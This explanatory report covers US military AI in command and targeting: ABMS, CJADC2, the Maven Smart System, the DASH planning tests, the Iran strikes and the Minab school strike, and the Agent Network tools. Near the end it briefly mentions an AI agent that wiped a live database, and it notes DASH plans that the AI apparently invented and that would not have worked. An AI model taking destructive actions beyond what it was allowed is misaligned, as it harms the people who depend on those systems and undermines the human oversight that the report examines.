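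According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Brigadier General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's side, replied that ABMS would keep working with defense contractors and cloud companies. The first product was to be cloud-based software for directing air defenses, with initial capabilities due in late 2023. The Air Force gave the company SAIC $112 million to integrate it, and NORTHCOM and the Air Force's Pacific command were to receive it first, according to the U.S. Air Force's *ABMS moves forward on cloud-based C2*.

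By September 2023 Cropsey sounded much like the auditors. In Defense One's *Connect everything?* (2023), he said people had talked for years about a network that would connect everything all the time, and "I'm not actually sure what that is." An engineer cannot build from that description. Cropsey wanted commanders to name a target and list what had to happen to strike it, how fast, and with what information. The Air Force could then work out how much AI and radio capacity it needed. His colleague Brigadier General Daniel Clayton called trying to connect everything "a bit of a fool's errand". The Air Force had spent a year focusing on the Pacific and identified six specific problems. Commanders put reliable networks, with software to support their decisions, at the top of the list.

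### Cargo planes without data links

In early 2024, General Mike Minihan, who commanded the Air Force's cargo and tanker aircraft, set out to connect a quarter of the fleet, about 250 aircraft, by 2025. His crews mostly learned what was happening around them by talking on the radio. "We have more connectivity in our cars," he said in Defense One's *Air Mobility commander pushes for connectivity for outdated mobility fleet* (2024). He proposed kits that crews could roll on board and plug in, at what he called a "very, very low price".

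Within months Minihan told Congress that he would miss the goal. The upgrades would cost $500 million, and the Air Force ranked spare parts higher, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AMC Boss*. If that sum was for the 250 aircraft, it would be $2 million per aircraft. Minihan argued, Defense One reported, that connecting even 20 percent of the fleet was already proving its value. One example was the US withdrawal from Niger, where crews used the new links while moving 641 passengers and more than 3,300 tons of cargo, according to Aviation Week. But they faced no enemy air force there, and Minihan himself said such operations paled beside a war in the Pacific. In February 2026 the fleet's interim commander, Lieutenant General Rebecca Sonkiss, was still telling an audience that "your mobility forces are not connected."

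In October 2024 the Air Force hired Leidos to lead planning, analysis and operations for the ABMS network, under a three-year, $303 million contract with an option for two more years. Defense One's *Air Force taps Leidos to lead digital infrastructure for connect-everything effort* (2024) is mostly an interview with Chad Haferbier, the Leidos manager in charge. He praised the Air Force for turning "lightning bolts on PowerPoint charts" into funded programs. He said his first task was to sit down with Air Force leaders and learn "what they want to field", a question similar to one GAO had asked more than four years earlier.

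The network was still a problem a year later. Cropsey, by then a major general, called the underlying infrastructure one of his biggest challenges and hoped to cut the systems to a "rational number", according to Defense One's *Air Force’s AI ambitions mean simplifying its tangle of networks* (2025).

### GAO looks at the whole plan

GAO's 2025 review covered every service and all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The Pentagon had asked for more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in fiscal 2025 but had no framework for tracking progress. Officials at several commands could not explain to GAO how their projects contributed to the plan. Air Force officials and some command officials said the existing strategies, architectures and campaign plans had not changed how they thought about command and control.

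The auditors found analysts still working from a "swivel chair", reading data on one screen and typing it into another system. Much of the cause was classification rules and agreements among allies, not technology. The originator of a document can mark it as closed to foreigners, and the mark is hard to remove even when sharing would help the United States. Officials said one secret database critical to working with Australia and Britain carried this mark. And if Australia and Japan have each agreed to share data with the United States but not with each other, the Pentagon cannot put both on the same network. The team in charge of CJADC2 told GAO that problems like these were beyond its authority, and the officials GAO interviewed did not know of anyone working on the classification rules.

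The plan had also shrunk since Hyten's speech. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regarded "every sensor-to-every shooter" as unrealistic and unhelpful. The Pentagon's data and AI office said there would be no single data repository for the whole department, which rules out a combat cloud that literally holds everything.

GAO made three recommendations. The Pentagon agreed to share lessons from experiments more widely and to address the main obstacles. It agreed only in part to build a framework for judging investments, because it expected an existing review process to do this once mature. All three recommendations were still open in July 2026, according to GAO.

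### A first version, in a secret place

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks told a Washington conference on February 21, 2024, that "the minimum viable capability for CJADC2 is real and ready now." "Minimum viable" is a software industry term for the smallest version that people can use. Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*, reported that she called the capability "low latency", meaning data arrived with little delay, and "extremely reliable". She would not say where it was or what it was for. Without knowing that, or whether anyone had tried to jam it, outsiders could not judge either claim.

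The first working version grew out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which NORTHCOM had started and the Pentagon's data and AI office revived in 2023. The office ran one about every 90 days, using live data on working military networks, and passed on whatever software proved useful. This was closer to Cropsey's advice than to the 2017 vision, because each experiment addressed a few specific problems.

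The best public evidence that the method produced results comes from GAO. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told the auditors that with tools from one experiment it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. The command gave no starting number or error rate. If the share of mistakes stayed the same, the number of mistakes also rose tenfold. GAO did not link these tools to the version Hicks announced, so the two may not be the same.

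### A hundredfold gain at Camp Pendleton

The Army tested the first version of CJADC2 that March at Project Convergence, which had moved to Camp Pendleton in California and now included the other services and allies such as Australia and Britain. Alex Miller, an adviser to the head of the Army, told reporters that data now reached weapons crews "two orders of magnitude" (about 100 times) faster than at the first Project Convergence. He said some work that had taken minutes now took seconds.

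Miller did not credit AI with most of this. "A lot of it was just making sure we didn’t over-classify things," he said in Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment*. With looser classification, soldiers could send data to allies and other services without passing it through a person first. The Army also replaced some of its PowerPoint slides and dashboards with a "kanban" board, a shared task board used by software teams that shows everyone the progress of each job. It used new targeting equipment too, including a ground station called TITAN, for which Palantir won a $178 million contract that week. Miller gave no figures for each change's contribution.

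Removing a manual step can by itself make delivery about 100 times faster. If a message waits five minutes for someone to clear it and then takes three seconds to cross the network, removing the wait cuts the total from 303 seconds to three with the same software and radios. The person in this example only checks who may see the data, so removing them risks a leaked secret rather than a mistaken strike. An experiment can relax such rules for a few weeks, but GAO found a year later that classification still held up data across the department, which suggests that the change had not spread far.

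Defense One's headline presented Miller's claim as a fall in "targeting time", but he was describing something narrower, the passing of data to weapons crews. The 20 seconds reported from Yuma in 2020 ran from the collection of sensor data to the order to fire. A hundredth of that is a fifth of a second, too short for an officer to read a recommendation, let alone approve it. No part of a 20-second sequence can have taken minutes, so Miller must have had a different process in mind, perhaps the exchange of data with other services and allies, most of which joined after the first event. It is also unclear whether "faster" meant a shorter wait for each message or more data per second. Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, who had run the Yuma demonstrations, spoke at Camp Pendleton of the amount of data.

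Coffman said that, besides acting faster, forces that shared the same picture could choose "the one shooter" for each target and stop wasting missiles, which the United States would struggle to replace in a long war. For comparison, Defense One noted that some Russian artillery crews in Ukraine, with drones and two years of practice but no advanced network, could target a position within three minutes of spotting it.

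## AI in war planning and targeting, 2024 to 2026

### The Maven Smart System

In May 2024 the Pentagon agreed to pay Palantir $480 million over five years for the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence data and manages targets. Commands had tried a prototype in the same experiments that led to the first version of CJADC2. According to Defense One's *Pentagon bets $480m on AI-fueled intel platform* (2024), the Joint Staff and five combatant commands would get the full product on June 1, and the number of users would grow from hundreds to thousands. The story's description of the product came largely from Palantir's managers, who said commanders usually learned their forces' positions from PowerPoint briefings once or twice a day, while Maven showed positions on a digital map using data from hundreds of sources.

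The software grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user carries out a strike with it. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target in drone or satellite pictures. The user selects the target, compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staffs used to need eight or nine systems to do this and had to move detections between them by hand.

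Much of the labor saved is clerical. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. However, the Iraq cell was working in combat, and CSIS gives no error rate for either team.

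Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Newer models may do better, but at those rates many of the 20 people would have to spend their day checking Maven's labels.

To make Maven permanent, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon in a March 9, 2026 memo to turn it into a program of record, an approved program with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. He wrote that this would bring "stable funding", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for Maven and the Joint Fires Network together. Harper (2026) reported in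 *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

By then Stanley was extending Maven to logistics, supply chains and budgets. He said it had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Using fewer systems reduces the chances to mistype a coordinate, but an error in Maven can reach everyone who uses it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has proposed similar software for ammunition resupply and the daily air plan.

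### Soldiers try the Army's new network

Maven mostly serves large headquarters, but the Army had more trouble getting data to the units that fire. In March and April 2025, it held Project Convergence at Fort Irwin, California, where all the services practiced retaking the base from an imaginary enemy. Defense One's *Army's latest networked-warfare experiment 'took back' Fort Irwin* (2025) reported that the exercise was the first in which the Army had put all the forces into one scenario. Robot boats swarmed enemy ships off San Diego, and robot ground vehicles of a kind the Army does not yet own led the assault.

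The Army was trying to give every command center the same display, an improvement on 2021, when a commander would have needed about four screens. But Major General Patrick Ellis said the data was still often in the wrong place or format, because the Army had bought "boxes that talk to boxes that talk to other boxes". Soldiers had to take data out of one box and translate it before they could use it, then translate it again to put it back. Defense One's account gives no times or hit rates, so it can't be compared with Yuma on speed.

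Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to replace the boxes. The 25th Infantry Division tried it in Hawaii in January and February 2026, and sending orders to fire digitally worked best. Approved orders reached a howitzer crew with no retyping and less risk of being misheard over the radio, according to U.S. Pacific Command. A sergeant major said the time saved let a crew fire and move before the enemy could fire back.

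Defense One's *25th ID helping the Army smooth out the wrinkles* (2026) described what did not work:

- In January the division could pass on all of Palantir's data, thousands of items, or none of it. Lockheed Martin and Palantir wrote an application to select items before the next exercise, which is a good advertisement for letting soldiers find the faults.
- Soldiers still swiveled between classified and unclassified computers, as GAO's auditors had found elsewhere. The division's commander said this took "hours and energy".
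- The system could not choose the best radio or satellite link by itself. Soldiers changed links by hand, and each change took "a significant engineering effort" to bring equipment back up.

Changing links by hand is a nuisance in an exercise and would be much worse in a war, because jamming would force units to do it repeatedly.

The division's commander, Major General John Bartholomees, wanted a shell to land less than four minutes after the division detected an enemy's radio signals. That time includes identifying and locating the enemy as well as the shell's flight, so it covers more than the 20 seconds from Yuma. The goal was for a single target, and he did not say how close his soldiers had come to meeting it.

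Defense One also reported that a 180-day Army task force was testing an operations center meant to fix battlefield data problems as they arose. Axios reported that after the July 2026 experiment at Fort Irwin, Army leaders judged NGC2 effective and said larger units would soon get it.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

The Air Force returned to software that proposes courses of action, the kind that had disappointed Roper in 2020. For DASH-2, an experiment near Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, seven teams of developers watched battle managers work, then had two weeks to write programs that matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Crews with the software competed against crews without it.

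Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people working alone produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced 10 in about eight seconds. The AI finished about 120 times faster and, because it also produced more plans, made about 400 times as many per minute.

Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the test, did not say how many. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day. Such a plan looks sound unless someone checks the weather. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in "checks and balances", and expected later versions to do better.

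The missing count matters because someone has to find the bad plans. If three of the ten plans are useless and an officer needs a minute to check each plan, the staff has seven good plans after 10 minutes and 8 seconds, or one every 87 seconds. People working alone produced one every 320 seconds. Assuming their plans needed no checking, the AI's speed advantage falls from 400 times to less than four.

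The Air Force said that in DASH-1, an earlier test that summer, AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made. That gain was smaller but more useful. A third test was under way when the general spoke in September 2025.

### Counting targets in Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. About two weeks later, Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) described how US Central Command chose targets. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Specialists match targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders. Maven speeds up several of these steps. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the command, said AI could do hours or days of work in seconds.

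Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven. Defense One described it as an add-on that helped users work with Maven's other parts and did not recommend targets. Air Force Times wrote that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Defense One mentioned the dispute only to argue that the company's concern with reliability did not fully explain the Pentagon's attitude.

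Stanley made the boldest claim for the software at an intelligence conference. He said the Army's artillery school teaches that one fire support cell can handle 13 or 14 targets a day, but that the military had handled "more than 1,000 a day" in Iran. He then restated the Iran figure as 13,000 over 38 days, according to AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026). The two Iran figures conflict, because 1,000 targets a day for 38 days would total 38,000.

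CSIS gives a count for the first day, and Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quotes a sworn statement by Stanley for the first 96 hours:

| Period | Targets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| 96 hours | 2,000 | 500 |
| 38 days | 13,000 | 342 |

So the claim fits the first day, when planners could use targets they had reviewed before the war. The average over the other 37 days was about 324.

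Stanley compared one cell with an entire campaign, so his comparison doesn't show how much Maven added unless the number of teams on the campaign is known. Even 342 a day is about 25 times what he said one cell could do, but 25 cells working the old way would have reached the same number.

The targets included more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air defense targets and 1,450 industrial ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Together, these made up 38 percent of all targets. Peak daily use of Maven's language models, measured in tokens (the fragments of text they process and produce), rose to about 45 times its earlier level, based on figures in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026). The Pentagon declined to give examples of what staffs had used the models for.

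The strikes did not end the war. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12. Defense One gave a total of 175.

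The building had once belonged to a neighboring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a fence had separated it from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed new public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, according to people who knew the investigation's preliminary findings. The Washington Post's sources also pointed to an intelligence error, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted.

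The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the change to the building in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody corrected the database. JADC2 was supposed to solve this problem. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

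Little evidence supports the conclusion of Defense One's March article that Maven had let targeting move faster than people could validate it. The label had been out of date for at least nine years, the analyst's note was more than six years old, and Central Command had reviewed targets before the war began, so the mistake went uncorrected through a long period without time pressure. Speed may still have mattered on the day, when staff had more than 1,000 targets to handle, but no public finding shows that it did.

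It is also not public whether Maven proposed the school as a target or whether a person checked it. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon both questions on March 12. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did this for the school. Former officials told the news site Semafor that people were to blame, not AI. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, also called the strike a human error, but judged that AI tools were "almost certainly" involved in tracking the target or choosing the weapon.

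The Pentagon had fewer people to catch such errors. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the department's civilian protection center by about 90 percent and Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one. Some targeting experts want more automated checks, such as software that compares each target with public maps and sends any discrepancy to a person. Such software might well have caught this error, because the school had its own website.

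In July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the investigation into the Iran school strike, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026).

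Stanley argued in May that people and machines checking each other would "drastically reduce the errors". Evidence from an earlier war, in Somalia, offers little support for his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early military AI there for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm increased after AI arrived, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The increase alone does not show that AI caused it.

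### Options "within seconds"

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for commanders. An AI agent is a system that uses other software to carry out a series of steps toward a goal. Tucker reported in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* that these agents will continuously scan intelligence feeds and military networks and offer target options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are among the main contractors.

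*DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, an announcement the Pentagon published under its new name, the Department of War, stated that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Whether this is true depends on what "select" means. If an agent reads 1,000 reports and presents five options, the commander chooses only among the options the agent kept. The department promised rigorous testing but published no error rates with the announcement.

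Tucker contrasted the promise with an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, however hard the task is. Some problems need more computation than any fixed limit allows, a result known as the time-hierarchy theorem. Sikka inferred that a model will make things up when a task needs more operations than its tokens provide.

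The argument is weaker than it sounds because it does not establish that targeting is one of those problems, and because an agent can write out more steps or hand a calculation to ordinary software. But extra steps take time, and the Pentagon promotes AI as a way to save seconds.

Tucker's other sources worried about controlling AI agents. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, had seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he cited a company whose agent wiped a live database. He said the danger was a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". A Defense Department intelligence security official described enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents, but said governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The official did not work on Agent Network, so the warning applies to agents across the department, not specifically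 to the targeting tool.

Two months earlier, Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) had noted a growing body of research showing that agents built on well-known language models behave unpredictably and dangerously even in harmless settings. The startup, EdgeRunner AI, offered a smaller model that former military operators had trained on military tasks.

### What an officer approves

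In response to such worries, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that AI may support the kill chain but must not control it. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command until 2019, favored using AI to help select targets because his staff used to leave much of their intelligence unread. Karen Gibson, the command's former intelligence director, said a commander would always be responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer".

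This settles whom to blame, but not how much the officer knows when approving a strike. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* gives the service's aim as "human decisions at machine speed". Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that targeting may move too fast for people to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

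The pace in Iran alone does not prove them right. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which is far too fast for one officer, but twenty officers sharing the work around the clock would have almost 29 minutes for each target. RUSI's analysts found the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear, and unless the number of reviewers is known, the speed is weak evidence of the quality of review.

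More time also helps only if the officer can check another source. At Minab, an officer who spent an hour with the official database would still have seen the building listed as military. Checking a recent photograph or searching for the school's name would have taken minutes. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argued that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, but analysts who see only an outdated label have no reason to question it.

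It is feasible to check every fixed target separately. If an analyst needed half an hour per target, 13,000 targets would take 6,500 hours, or about 171 hours a day over 38 days. That is the work of 22 people on eight-hour shifts, and they could do much of it before a war. Adding analysts would not give more time to check a missile launcher that will drive away in five minutes, so the commander has to decide beforehand how much certainty a strike requires. An agent that delivers options in seconds leaves more of those five minutes for checking only if nobody uses the time saved to strike sooner.
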